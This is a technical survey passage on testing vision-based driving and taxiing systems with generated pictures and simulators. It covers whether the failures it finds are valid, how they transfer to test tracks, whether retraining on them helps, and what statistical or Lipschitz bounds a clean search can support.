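As $t$ grows, $q$ tends to rise and $r$ tends to fall, so their product should be highest at an intermediate $t$, though that value varies a great deal. With the smaller step size, the GAN produced misclassified digits from only 8 of 99 seeds, and people confirmed 5 of them as real failures. With steps ten times as large, it succeeded from 96 seeds, and people confirmed 42. For diffusion on house numbers, the larger steps raised the number of misclassified pictures from 66 to 95 but cut the confirmed failures from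 15 to 4.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels overall, and their totals mostly support this. People confirmed 271 of 715 failures (38 per cent) with small steps and 363 of 1,104 (33 per cent) with large ones. But the comparison is a weak test of the effect of distance. The search doubles its step whenever a round brings no improvement, so a search that starts with small steps may not keep taking them.

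Any search that stops as soon as the classifier changes its answer returns a picture just beyond the classifier's boundary between two classes. If the classifier is good, that boundary is close to where people would draw it, so the picture will often look ambiguous to people too. Improving the classifier could therefore raise the share of false reports. Riccio and Tonella cite their own earlier work, in which pictures that fooled a high-quality network were more likely to be invalid than those that fooled a poor one.

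One remedy is to keep the search away from unusual latent vectors. Riccio and Tonella think this is why Feature Perturbations did much better than Sinvad on pizza images, where people confirmed all 20 of Feature Perturbations' failures but only about 5 of Sinvad's. Both used the same GAN, but Feature Perturbations kept the model's internal values within the range seen in training. Maryam and colleagues applied a similar limit in their experiments.

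*Truncation* is a gentler version. It pulls a latent code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w).$$

At $\psi = 1$ the code is unchanged, and at $\psi = 0.6$ it keeps 60 per cent of its distance from the average. Lowering $\psi$ makes the generated pictures more typical but also more alike. Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 failures of a digit classifier at each of several settings and asked two people whether each picture was a valid example of its class. They accepted 11 of 25 without truncation, 20 at $\psi = 0.6$ and 17 at $\psi = 0.5$. Across the same three settings, the average visual difference between accepted pictures fell from 0.194 to 0.152 to 0.143.

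The improvement from 11 to 20 is probably real, but the difference between 20 and 17 could easily be chance, so 0.6 is at best a rough guide. On small colour photographs, the gain was only from 13 to 17. The question was also easier than Riccio and Tonella's. Someone who is told that a squiggle is supposed to be a 5 may accept it, even if they would have called it a 6 unprompted.

It may be better to choose $\psi$ separately for each seed, lowering it only until the picture becomes acceptable. For handwritten digits, this produced 15 accepted failures from 161 seeds, or one per 11 seeds, compared with one per 46 without truncation. The accepted pictures were also more varied than at any fixed $\psi$. It had no such benefit on the colour photographs, where a fixed $\psi$ of 0.5 needed fewer than half as many seeds.

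### From the simulator to the test track

A simulator avoids most of these difficulties because it records what it has drawn. But a simulated failure can still be an artefact of the simulation, and one way to check is to stage the same situation with a real car.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a Lincoln saloon running the open-source driving software Apollo. They built a virtual copy of a test facility in California and wrote a Scenic program in which the car turns right while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. The program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The researchers ran 1,294 simulations with VerifAI. In 2 per cent of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which the researchers counted as unsafe.

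They picked two unsafe cases and five safe ones, then repeated them on the track with a dummy on a motorised platform. Preparing the equipment took eight people half a day.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe (5 cases) | 15 | 1 |

If the simulation had no predictive value, a split this uneven would have happened by chance about 1 time in 100. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the eight unsafe runs are repeats of only two situations.

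The track results also varied a lot between runs. In one of the safe cases, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. A single safe run on the track is therefore weak evidence against a simulated failure. If a case has a five in eight chance of being unsafe on each run, one run will look safe 38 per cent of the time, and three runs will all look safe about 5 per cent of the time.

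Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings and attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, typically because the car kept switching between yielding and going first. They attributed one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. Only one, the run that ended in the collision, was a perception failure, in which the software missed the dummy for at least a second. Another run of the same case was unsafe because of planning, so a case can be unsafe both in simulation and on the track without the same component being at fault. The software also relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect obstacles. These tests are good evidence that dangerous situations carry over from simulation to reality, but they provide little evidence about misclassified camera pictures.

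### When simulators disagree

Few testers have a test track, so many compare several simulators instead. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested three lane-keeping networks in two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity. They grouped the test roads by number of turns and sharpness of bend, and estimated each group's probability of failure by multiplying its failure rates in the two simulators. A group with a failure rate of 80 per cent in one simulator and 10 per cent in the other gets a combined score of 8 per cent. They checked how well this score matched the failures in a third simulator, a detailed model of a 1:16-scale electric car.

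For the Dave-2 network, the correlation with the third simulator was 0.65 for BeamNG, 0.58 for Udacity and 0.71 for the two combined. The combination had the highest correlation in four of six such comparisons, fell between the two simulators in one, and was worse than either in the other. Biagiola and colleagues had to use a simulator in place of the real world, although earlier work had found that networks steered the model car and the physical one in statistically similar ways.

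*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* presents *MultiSim*, a method that searches with two simulators and favours roads on which the car leaves its lane in both by a similar distance. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco then reran a selection of the failures five times in a third simulator, and called a failure valid only if the car failed every time. "Valid" here means that other simulators reproduce the failure, not that a person can recognise a picture. On average, 70 per cent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47 per cent for searches that used one simulator.

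That comparison slightly favours MultiSim, because its failures have already occurred in two simulators and need to recur in only one more, whereas a failure from a single simulator must recur in two. The number of confirmed failures is a fairer measure, and on it the best single-simulator search for Dave-2 did about as well as the best pair. The choice of pair also mattered a great deal. BeamNG and Donkey, the simulator of the small electric car, reached 99 per cent with Dave-2 but only 25 per cent with a network that also used planned waypoints.

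Agreement between simulators is reasonable evidence that a failure doesn't come from a bug in one of them, but it can't rule out a flaw they share. All three simulators in these studies show a plain road on flat green grass, and a network might fail on all of them because it has never seen such a bare landscape. Discarding every failure that appears in only one simulator is also risky, because that simulator may be the one that gets the relevant detail right.

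### Comparing with real pictures

A network may give similar answers for a simulated picture and a real one while relying on different parts of the scene. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method to check for this. The study used 2,126 pairs of pictures, each consisting of a real photograph taken from a car and a rendered copy of the same scene.

1. Look for a small change to the picture that pushes the network's output towards a chosen target. The pixels that have to change most are the ones the output depends on.
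2. Use a second network to divide the picture into 19 kinds of thing, such as road, building and sky.
3. Calculate the average amount of change $c_k$ in the area that each kind $k$ covers.
4. Compare the real and simulated pictures by

$$\frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19}\left(c_k^{\text{real}} - c_k^{\text{sim}}\right)^2.$$

Walls, sky and open ground mattered more to a steering network in the simulated pictures than in the real ones, while traffic signs, lorries and buildings mattered less. Buildings also mattered less in simulation to two networks that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. A developer could use these differences to decide which parts of a simulator to improve.

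The steering results are the least reliable. In a sample of 50 simulated pictures, the change in step 1 typically left the steering output 0.40 away from its target, well above the 0.08 that Safaei and colleagues regarded as close enough. The method also needs a photograph of the same scene for each simulated picture. A tester who has that photograph can check a misclassified picture by running the classifier on the photograph. Comparing the scene parts is useful afterwards, to explain why the two answers differ.

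Matching photographs may already exist in recorded driving data. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching recordings for a scenario in which the system failed in simulation, then running the system on the recordings that match. The tester writes the scenario as a program in Scenic, for example one in which a car follows its lane and changes lane when it comes within 1 to 15 metres of a stationary car. A recording matches if its first moment is a possible starting scene of the program and every relevant road user then behaves as the program allows. Extra road users don't prevent a match.

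Kim and colleagues report that their algorithm finds matches more accurately than leading commercial vision-language models and is orders of magnitude faster. Searching recordings is much cheaper than hiring a test track, and it works well for testing classifiers, which need only the recorded pictures. It is less suitable for testing whole systems, because the recorded car will not brake or swerve in response to the software under test.

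The search can use only what the labels record. In the VerifAI experiment, a broken-down orange car made a network miss traffic cones. If the labels give every vehicle's position but not its colour, a search for that scenario would return broken-down cars of every colour. If the search returns nothing, the data lack the scenario, but the failure could still be real.

### Can an unrealistic failure reveal a real weakness?

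Defenders of these methods can reply that an unrealistic picture can still be informative. A person easily recognises a car in a crude rendering, so a network that misses it must be relying on something other than what makes it a car. The same dependence might cause errors on the road in conditions that nobody has photographed yet. For example, the rendering of the orange car may have been crude, but orange cones are hard to make out against an orange background in any picture.

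This reply works only for pictures that are valid and correctly labelled. If a picture of a 5 has turned into a picture of a 1, a network that classifies it as a 1 has not shown a weakness. The reply is also easy to overuse, because almost any artefact can be called a hidden weakness if nobody has to show that the weakness exists outside the simulator.

A tester can show that a failure is real by changing the suspected cause while keeping the artificial look the same, then repeating the comparison with real pictures. Suppose a network misses 40 per cent of rendered cars at dusk and 10 per cent at noon. The tester then collects 100 real photographs of cars at each time of day, and the network misses 12 at dusk and 2 at noon. If the time of day made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 100 times. The failure rates were greatly exaggerated in the simulator,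 but dusk is a problem in real photographs too. If the network had missed 2 cars at each time, the effect of dusk would probably be an artefact of the simulator, or at least too small to matter much.

For the green vehicles in SeFaR, a tester could first have the image editor redraw each picture without changing anything, then try a different editor, and then use photographs of real green vehicles at similar distances. Each step takes more effort than the one before, so it makes sense to do them in this order and run road or track tests only for the failures that these checks don't rule out.

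## Do the misclassifications make the whole system fail, and does retraining on them help?

A misclassified picture can be clear, realistic and correctly labelled and still do no harm, because the system may not depend on the classifier at that moment. A tester can check this by putting the picture back into the situation it came from and running the whole system. In simulated cars and aircraft, many errors caused failures. Retraining on new pictures usually reduced them, but it is less clear that the new pictures had to be ones the model got wrong.

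### From a misclassified picture to a collision

In the braking study, Dreossi and colleagues took combinations of speed and distance that lie in the region of uncertainty, paired them with dark pictures (brightness 0.2), and ran the simulation with AlexNet as the classifier.

| Speed | Distance | Sideways position of the obstacle | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | 0.5 (centre) | −24.60 |
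| 27 mph | 45 m | 0.5 (centre) | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | 1.0 (right) | +9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.5 (centre) | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.0 (left) | +12.41 |

The simulation doesn't stop at the impact, so a robustness value of −24.60 means the car ended up 24.6 metres past the point of collision.

The runs at 27 and 31 mph are the best evidence that the classifier was to blame. In each pair, the speed and distance are the same and only the obstacle's sideways position differs. The simulation tracks distance along the road and nothing else, so moving the obstacle sideways changes the picture but not the physics. AlexNet recognised the car at the side of the road, and the brakes worked. (On a real road, the move might also take the obstacle out of the car's path.)

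Other misclassifications were harmless. At 28 mph and 50 metres, 24 mph and 35 metres, and 25 mph and 45 metres, the car stopped between 7 and 10 metres short of the obstacle. The last result is odd because the car had a bad collision when it started 40 metres away. If the classifier misses the obstacle, the radar should detect it at 30 metres in both cases. Dreossi and colleagues don't explain the difference. The car's speed may have changed over the extra five metres, or the controller may have been in a different braking mode. Either way, a tester can't assume that a situation is dangerous because a neighbouring one is, and has to simulate each one.

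Inception-v3's isolated error made no difference, because it corresponds to a distance of 4.88 metres, well within radar range.

In the cow study, braking depended on the network's answer, so Dreossi and colleagues skipped the region of uncertainty and ran the simulator directly with the misclassified pictures. Most of these pictures led to a collision. The share of errors that make the whole system fail seems to depend at least as much on the system's other safeguards as on the classifier.

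### Failures that single pictures don't reveal

Testing pictures one at a time can also make a system look safer than it is. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compared offline and online testing of three networks that steer a car from camera pictures. In offline testing, the tester gives the network a fixed series of pictures and compares its steering angles with the correct ones. In online testing, the network steers a simulated car, so each steering angle affects the next picture.

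The study tested three networks in 90 scenarios. A network passed offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The offline and online results differed in 46, 63 and 60 per cent of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of these 152 cases, the network passed offline but failed online. On one drive, the error was below 1 degree on every picture, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

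Small errors in the same direction add up. The 2.5-degree limit assumes that an error lasts 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second), which moves the car sideways by

$$8.33 \times 2.7 \times \sin 2.5^\circ \approx 0.98 \text{ metres}.$$

By the same arithmetic, an error of 1 degree takes about 7 seconds to move the car a metre. A stricter limit would have removed some of the disagreement but would not have solved the problem, because the average size of the errors doesn't show whether they cancel out.

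### Diagnosing TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues found failures in TaxiNet, the camera-guided system for taxiing aircraft, and then retrained the network. Boeing gave them the network without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they couldn't guess its weak spots from gaps in the data.

The search varied six parameters, and each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so the requirement gave it ten seconds to get close:

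$$\varphi = F_{[0,10]}\,G\,(|\mathrm{CTE}(t)| \leq 1.5).$$

Here CTE is the distance from the centreline in metres, $F_{[0,10]}$ means "at some moment in the first ten seconds", and $G$ means "from then on". TaxiNet met this requirement in 55.2 per cent of over 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

These totals don't explain the failures, so Fremont and colleagues plotted each run's robustness value against individual parameters and drew a line through the medians. The plots showed the failures in the early morning, at the runway intersection and on clear afternoons. The researchers attributed the early-morning failures to dim light.

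The experiment with shadows switched off is strong evidence about the afternoon failures because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs. Both sets used a clear sky, the same starting position and the same times of day.

Since the shadow was not a parameter, an automatic analysis of the six parameters could at most have shown that the system did badly on clear afternoons. A person had to look at the pictures to work out why. With more parameters, or with failures that depend on three or four of them at once, plots like these would be much harder to interpret.

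To find out whether the network or the controller was at fault, the researchers also repeated the failing runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement. Dreossi and colleagues used the same "always right" classifier to compute the region of uncertainty, but here it was used after the search. The result shows that none of these failures would have happened without the network's errors. It doesn't show that the controller was as good as it could be, because one that smoothed the estimates over time might have tolerated some of the errors.

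### Explaining failures automatically

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) tried to automate the diagnosis in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*. They looked for short rules that separate a detector's failures from its successes. They wrote four Scenic programs, rendered 950 pictures from each with the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and ran SqueezeDet on the pictures. They then used standard algorithms to search for scene conditions, such as distance or car model, that were associated with errors.

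In one scenario, a car pokes out over a traffic island, and SqueezeDet failed on 34.7 per cent of the pictures. The best rule for identifying failures was that the car was of one particular model, within 8.84 metres, and in a certain part of the scene. Kim and colleagues added this rule to the Scenic program and generated 500 new pictures, and SqueezeDet failed on 87.2 per cent of them. Testing on new pictures matters because an algorithm that tries enough rules will find some that fit the old failures by luck. In the other three scenarios, the best rules raised the failure rate from 27.7 to 44.9 per cent, from 38.3 to 83.4, and from 10.4 to 57.3.

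The rules covered few of the failures in the test pictures, and some covered none. Some were also hard to interpret. For example, the rule for the fourth scenario listed three car models and limits on three colour values, which doesn't suggest an obvious cause. In the second scenario, the game added pedestrians that nobody had asked for, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. The rules couldn't include the pedestrians because the game didn't record them.

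In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues analysed an error table instead. Their generator had 14 parameters, including the background, up to three cars and their positions, brightness, and contrast. For the ordered parameters, they used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the failures varied most. Across 500 failures, the first car's sideways position had the largest weight in that direction (0.74), followed by brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44).

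They first explain that a large weight marks a quantity that hardly matters, because the network fails whatever its value. They then conclude the opposite, that the large weights show the network is sensitive to these three quantities. The first interpretation makes more sense, but it still requires comparing the failures with all the pictures tested, because if the generator varied the car's position most, position would also vary most among the failures.

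For unordered quantities, they counted combinations. A forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera appeared in 13 of the 500 failures. They summarised this as a failure to detect white cars driving away on forest roads. Again, the count means little unless we know how often the same combination appeared among the pictures the network got right.

Failures found in a latent space have no named quantities to tabulate. In *Defuse*, Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021) grouped the latent codes of misclassified pictures into clusters and had people identify what each cluster contained. Five people labelled each of ten pictures per cluster. If the majority label differed from the classifier's answer for more than half of the pictures, they treated the cluster as a real weakness and gave everything in it the most common label. They labelled traffic signs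 themselves because the task needs special knowledge. One cluster contained 50 km/h signs that the classifier read as 80 km/h.

This saves a lot of work, since ten pictures are enough to label hundreds, but the labels are not always reliable. For the clusters of misclassified house numbers, only about two thirds of the votes on a typical picture went to the most popular label.

### Retraining TaxiNet

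Fremont and colleagues first retrained TaxiNet on completely new training sets of the original size, then tried adding 20 per cent more pictures to one of those sets and continuing the training.

| Training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random points | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, Halton points | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set with extra weight on two difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |
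| New random set plus 20% more random pictures | 85% | |
| New random set plus 20% from a learned distribution of failures | 82% | |
| New random set plus 20% from the runway intersection | 73% | |

Most of the improvement came from the new random set, which didn't target failures. That set covered the same range of times, weather and positions as the tests, and the original set may not have. The retrained network also performed consistently throughout the day, so the problem with shadows went away even though no one had deliberately added pictures of shadows.

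With about 4,000 runs, the difference between 82 and 83 per cent could easily be due to chance. The drop from 3.9 to 0.6 per cent is too large to be explained that way, but it may come from random variation in training rather than from the Halton points. Training several networks on each kind of training set would show which explanation is right.

Neither of these networks handled the runway intersection well, so Fremont and colleagues trained another on a set in which half of the pictures, instead of a fifth, came from between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway. They also gave more weight to the first 400 metres. With this network, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Over the rest of the runway, the network did worse than the other two retrained ones. This is unsurprising, because only a tenth of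 its training pictures came from the stretch between 400 and 1,200 metres, down from two fifths.

The last three rows of the table are the fairest test of targeted pictures because each network received the same number of extra pictures. Random pictures gave the best results. Pictures from the failure distribution did not help overall, and pictures of the intersection lowered the success rate from 82 to 73 per cent. Fremont and colleagues conclude that a larger training set made from scratch works at least as well as adding failures, and that even 86 per cent is far too low for a safety-critical system.

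### Training on the failures themselves

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* gives more favourable evidence for retraining on misclassified pictures. Dreossi and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 generated pictures. On ordinary test pictures from the same generator, its *precision* (the share of its reported boxes that were right) and *recall* (the share of cars it found) were both 98 per cent. They then collected 1,500 misclassified pictures with each of four sampling methods, added half to the training set, and kept the other half for testing. The table shows the results on a mixture of the four test sets.

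| Training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.641 | 0.763 |
| With cropping, flipping and blurring | 0.699 | 0.814 |
| With failures from random points | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| With failures from Halton points | 0.798 | 0.883 |
| With failures from cross-entropy search | 0.784 | 0.787 |
| With failures from random points kept far apart | 0.767 | 0.882 |

Retraining on the misclassified pictures helped more than retraining on pictures cropped and blurred in the usual way. However, the ones found by the cross-entropy search improved recall only slightly, probably because that search finds many similar pictures.

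Part of this gain would have appeared even if the added pictures had not helped, because the test pictures are ones that the *original* network got wrong. Suppose a network misclassifies 5 per cent of pictures, and half of its errors depend on the random numbers that started its training. A second network, trained on the same data from a different start, would also misclassify 5 per cent, but its accuracy on the first network's errors would be 50 per cent, compared with zero for the first network. The comparison with the cropped and blurred set partly allows for this, because the network given those pictures was also retrained. A better comparison would add 750 ordinary new pictures from the generator, which is what worked best for TaxiNet.

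Dreossi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times, and precision and recall on ordinary test pictures both rose to almost 99.7 per cent. Adding more misclassified pictures to the training set did not always help. In the third round, the best network was trained with the second-smallest of the four amounts tried.

Using the error table to guide the search towards certain cars and backgrounds produced 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random points and 287 for Halton points. Adding only 250 of these pictures to the training set gave about the same accuracy as adding 750 failures from random points.

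Slack and colleagues report even larger gains. They generated 256 pictures from each cluster for retraining and another 256 for testing, and trained on a weighted sum of the usual loss and the loss on the failures:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(D_f).$$

| Task | Accuracy on failure clusters | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 29.1% → 96.4% | 98.3% → 99.1% |
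| House numbers | 31.2% → 99.9% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | 27.8% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 97.7% |

The high scores on the clusters mean that the network learned to handle pictures very similar to those it had just trained on. It is hard to tell whether it learned anything more general. Slack and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary test pictures as minor, but for traffic signs the error rate rose from 1.3 to 2.3 per cent, or roughly 60 more misread signs among about 6,300. Retraining may do more harm than good if the pictures in the clusters are rare on real roads.

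Higher accuracy on pictures may not prevent collisions either. The Berkeley researchers who ran the cow study retrained their detector with the misclassified pictures, and it reached about 92 per cent accuracy on validation pictures. In the simulator, the car still hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed, because the network recognised it sooner and the car braked earlier.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

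Newer studies measure the behaviour of the whole system more carefully. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained driving models that plan a path from camera pictures and a navigation instruction. In their main test, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They built the scenes from recordings of real streets and inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian.

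They divided the scenarios into four groups by how soon the car would reach the pedestrian, and measured the failure rate $m(b)$ in each group $b$. The share of new training scenarios for each group was

$$q(b) = \frac{\max\{m(b), \epsilon\}}{\sum_{b'} \max\{m(b'), \epsilon\}},$$

where the small number $\epsilon$ ensures that no group gets nothing. If the failure rates were 60, 40, 20 and 0 per cent and $\epsilon$ were 0.05, the shares would be 48, 32, 16 and 4 per cent. They recomputed the shares after each of five rounds.

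A model called ReCogDrive produced collision-free plans 75.1 per cent of the time after training with this method, and about 69 per cent of the time after an equal amount of training on evenly distributed scenarios. When the shares of training scenarios were fixed after the first round, the rate was 72.3 per cent. Concentrating on failures therefore helped modestly here, and continuing to measure where they occurred also helped.

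Retraining that improved a model's plans did not always improve its driving. When the models controlled the simulated car, retraining cut ReCogDrive's collisions with the pedestrian from 43.6 to 9.8 per cent of runs. But it raised AutoVLA's from 35.6 to 74.9 per cent, even though that model's rate of collision-free plans had more than doubled, so a tester who checked only the plans would have missed the increase. Luo and colleagues then trained both models on situations that arose while the models were driving, and collisions fell to 4.9 per cent for ReCogDrive and 12.3 per cent for AutoVLA.

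A model can also avoid collisions by braking all the time. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues paired each scenario with an identical one without the pedestrian. When they trained without these pairs, the rate of collision-free plans rose from 75.1 to 94.4 per cent, but progress along the empty road fell from 0.669 to 0.224 on a scale where higher is better. The same could happen with the emergency brake. Every picture in the highway cube contains a car, so a classifier retrained only on its failures there could learn to label every picture "car".

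Robotics studies also support training on data that targets failures. *F4R* (2026) describes a method that rebuilds a robot's failures in simulation and trains on variations of them. The real robot then succeeded in 93.75 per cent of the original situations and 90 per cent of those in which it had failed. Training on human demonstrations of the failed situations instead gave success rates of 91.25 and 71.25 per cent, respectively. *Fail2Progress* (2025) found that simulated data aimed at a failure worked much better than adding more data.

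The apparent conflict with the TaxiNet result probably comes from differences in what the training data already covered. About a tenth of the pictures in TaxiNet's new random set already came from the intersection, so the extra ones added little variety. A robot that fails in a situation missing from its training data has much more to gain from a few examples of that situation.

### Do the gains hold outside the sampled region?

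Most of these tests can't show whether retraining helps on other pictures, because the training and test pictures came from the same generator and the same ranges. Dreossi and colleagues did this deliberately in 2018 so that differences between data sources wouldn't affect the comparison, and left real photographs for later work. Their retrained detector may have learned to recognise cars better, or just how their program pastes cars onto backgrounds.

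There is some evidence about how retraining affects nearby situations. TaxiNet got worse on the parts of the runway that its specialised training set neglected. Luo and colleagues trained their models to stop at stop signs after the pedestrian training, and the rate of collision-free plans for pedestrians fell only from 76.5 to 73.3 per cent for ReCogDrive and from 57.9 to 56.9 per cent for AutoVLA. But AutoVLA then stopped correctly in 59.9 per cent of cases, compared with 89.7 per cent when it learned the task from its original state. In *Fail2Progress*, every method did somewhat worse in situations absent from all the training data, though the targeted method still did well.

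There is less evidence from outside the generator. Luo and colleagues tested ReCogDrive in a full-sized car on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, and the version retrained on plans did so in four. If the two were equally safe, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The version with the best results in simulation passed safely in only two trials. Luo and colleagues suggest that its extra training improved the first step of each plan but made the rest worse. *F4R*'s results are more encouraging because they come from a real robot, but its simulation was a copy of that robot's workspace and must be rebuilt whenever the workspace changes.

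For the emergency brake, a tester could retrain one copy of the classifier on misclassified pictures that the search found and another on the same number of ordinary pictures from the cube, with empty roads in both sets. The tester would then test both copies on new pictures from the cube, pictures of roads and weather that the cube leaves out, pictures from a different generator, and real photographs. If the copy trained on failures does better than the other only on the new pictures from the cube, it has probably learned patterns specific to the generator's pictures. The tester should also run both copies in the braking simulation, at the speeds and distances where the original classifier caused a collision and at some where it didn't.

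## What does a search that finds no failures show?

A search that finds no misclassified pictures can support a definite conclusion in three situations. If the tester drew the points independently at random, the result puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the tester knows how fast the model's output can change between neighbouring points, the result can sometimes rule out failures. And for a few simple alterations of a photograph, a program can check every picture they can produce.

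### An upper limit on the failure rate

As before, $n$ independent random points all miss failures that fill a share $p$ of the space with probability $(1-p)^n$. This equals a small chosen value $\delta$ when $p = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$, so if the true rate were any higher, a clean result would be less likely than $\delta$. The tester can therefore state, with confidence $1-\delta$, that

$$p \leq 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

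| Clean random samples | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The last row is expensive. If an image generator takes two seconds per picture, 3 million pictures take 69 days.

The 95 per cent means that a model with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass a test of 299 samples at most 5 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the limit. A tester who keeps drawing new sets of 299 until one has no failures has about an even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts, even if the model fails on 1 per cent of pictures. Retraining the model on the failures and testing it again on the same 299 points is no better, because the points it failed on are now in its training data.

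The limit also applies only to the distribution and generator that the tester used. In the earlier example, the network misses every car 58 to 60 metres away. Sampling 299 pictures evenly in distance will almost certainly reveal this, but if the tester samples evenly in inverse distance, there is a 13 per cent chance that the network classifies all 299 correctly. The tester would then report a failure rate below 1 per cent, which is true only for that way of sampling. The limit doesn't account for rain or any other quantity that the parameter space leaves out.

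### Halton points and adaptive searches

The formula doesn't apply directly to low-discrepancy points. A Halton sequence gives the same points every time, so a network whose failures lie in the gaps between them will always pass, no matter how much of the cube those gaps fill. The formula also doesn't apply directly to an adaptive search, because 250 tests around one weak spot provide very little information about the rest of the cube.

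Repeating the search with several independent random shifts of the whole set of points partly solves this problem. Each shifted point is equally likely to land anywhere in the region, so one shifted set misses failures of total volume $p$ with probability at most $1-p$. After $R$ sets with no failures, the guaranteed upper limit on $p$ is $1-\delta^{1/R}$. For ten sets of 100 points, this limit is 26 per cent, much weaker than the 0.3 per cent for 1,000 independent points.

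The guarantee is this weak because failures could be arranged in the same pattern as the points, so that all 100 hit or all 100 miss. Real failures probably form more compact regions, which evenly spaced points are good at hitting, but the tester would have to assume they do. It is simpler to draw 299 independent points for the limit and use the rest of the budget for Halton points or an adaptive search.

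### Ruling out failures between the samples

A different argument uses the model's *margin* $m(a)$, which is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The model is right wherever the margin is positive. Suppose the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the parameter space. (Such an $L$ is called a *Lipschitz constant*.) Suppose also that every point $a$ lies within distance $r$ of some sampled point $s$. Then

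$$m(a) \geq m(s) - L\,r.$$

If every sampled margin exceeds $L\,r$, the right-hand side is always positive, so the region contains no failures. This holds for any distribution, and the samples don't have to be random. With $L = 4$ and $r = 0.1$, for example, every sampled margin must exceed 0.4. If one sample has a margin of 0.3, the tester can sample more densely around it.

The difficulty is that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1, a tester can get within 0.1 of every input in each coordinate by placing samples at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on every axis. This takes $5^3 = 125$ points in three dimensions, 15,625 in six and about 9.8 million in ten. Halving the distance $r$ to 0.05 in ten dimensions multiplies the number of points by 1,024.

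Grids do well by this standard, despite their other weaknesses. In the two-parameter pedestrian test of Majumdar and colleagues, the largest empty box among 100 Halton points filled 4.1 per cent of the space. An empty square could therefore span at most 0.2 of each parameter's range, so any situation away from the edges had a test within about 0.1 of the range on both axes, or 0.8 metres per second of walking speed and 3 metres of distance. A grid of 10 by 10 points would halve both figures.

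### Why $L$ is rarely known

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input gives an upper limit that is easy to compute. But this product can be far too high, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), because the differences that one layer stretches most are seldom the ones that the next layer stretches most. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, the product is about a million, and with $L$ that high, no realistic number of samples would be enough.

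Measuring slopes between sampled points has the opposite problem, because the steepest measured slope is only a lower bound on $L$. The margin may change faster elsewhere. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) makes the same point about estimates from finite samples.

The generation function adds another problem, because the picture can change abruptly between nearby settings. If the rain in the flight simulator X-Plane appears all at once when the setting reaches its threshold, no finite $L$ bounds the change. *COMMIT* (2024), which certifies systems that combine several sensors, depends on a similar assumption about how pictures change between nearby settings. The paper reports that the assumption is hard to prove and instead checks it on randomly chosen intervals of 0.06 degrees of rotation. The assumption held on those intervals, which is encouraging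 but doesn't prove that it holds everywhere.

In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the covering idea to rotated, shifted and resized photographs. They proved that these alterations change a picture at a limited rate if the program making them blends neighbouring pixels. Their tool, GeoRobust, divides the parameter space into boxes, tests the centre of each, and keeps splitting the boxes that could contain the lowest margin. It estimates how low the margin could go by taking the lowest value found and subtracting the steepest measured slope times the size of the surrounding box.

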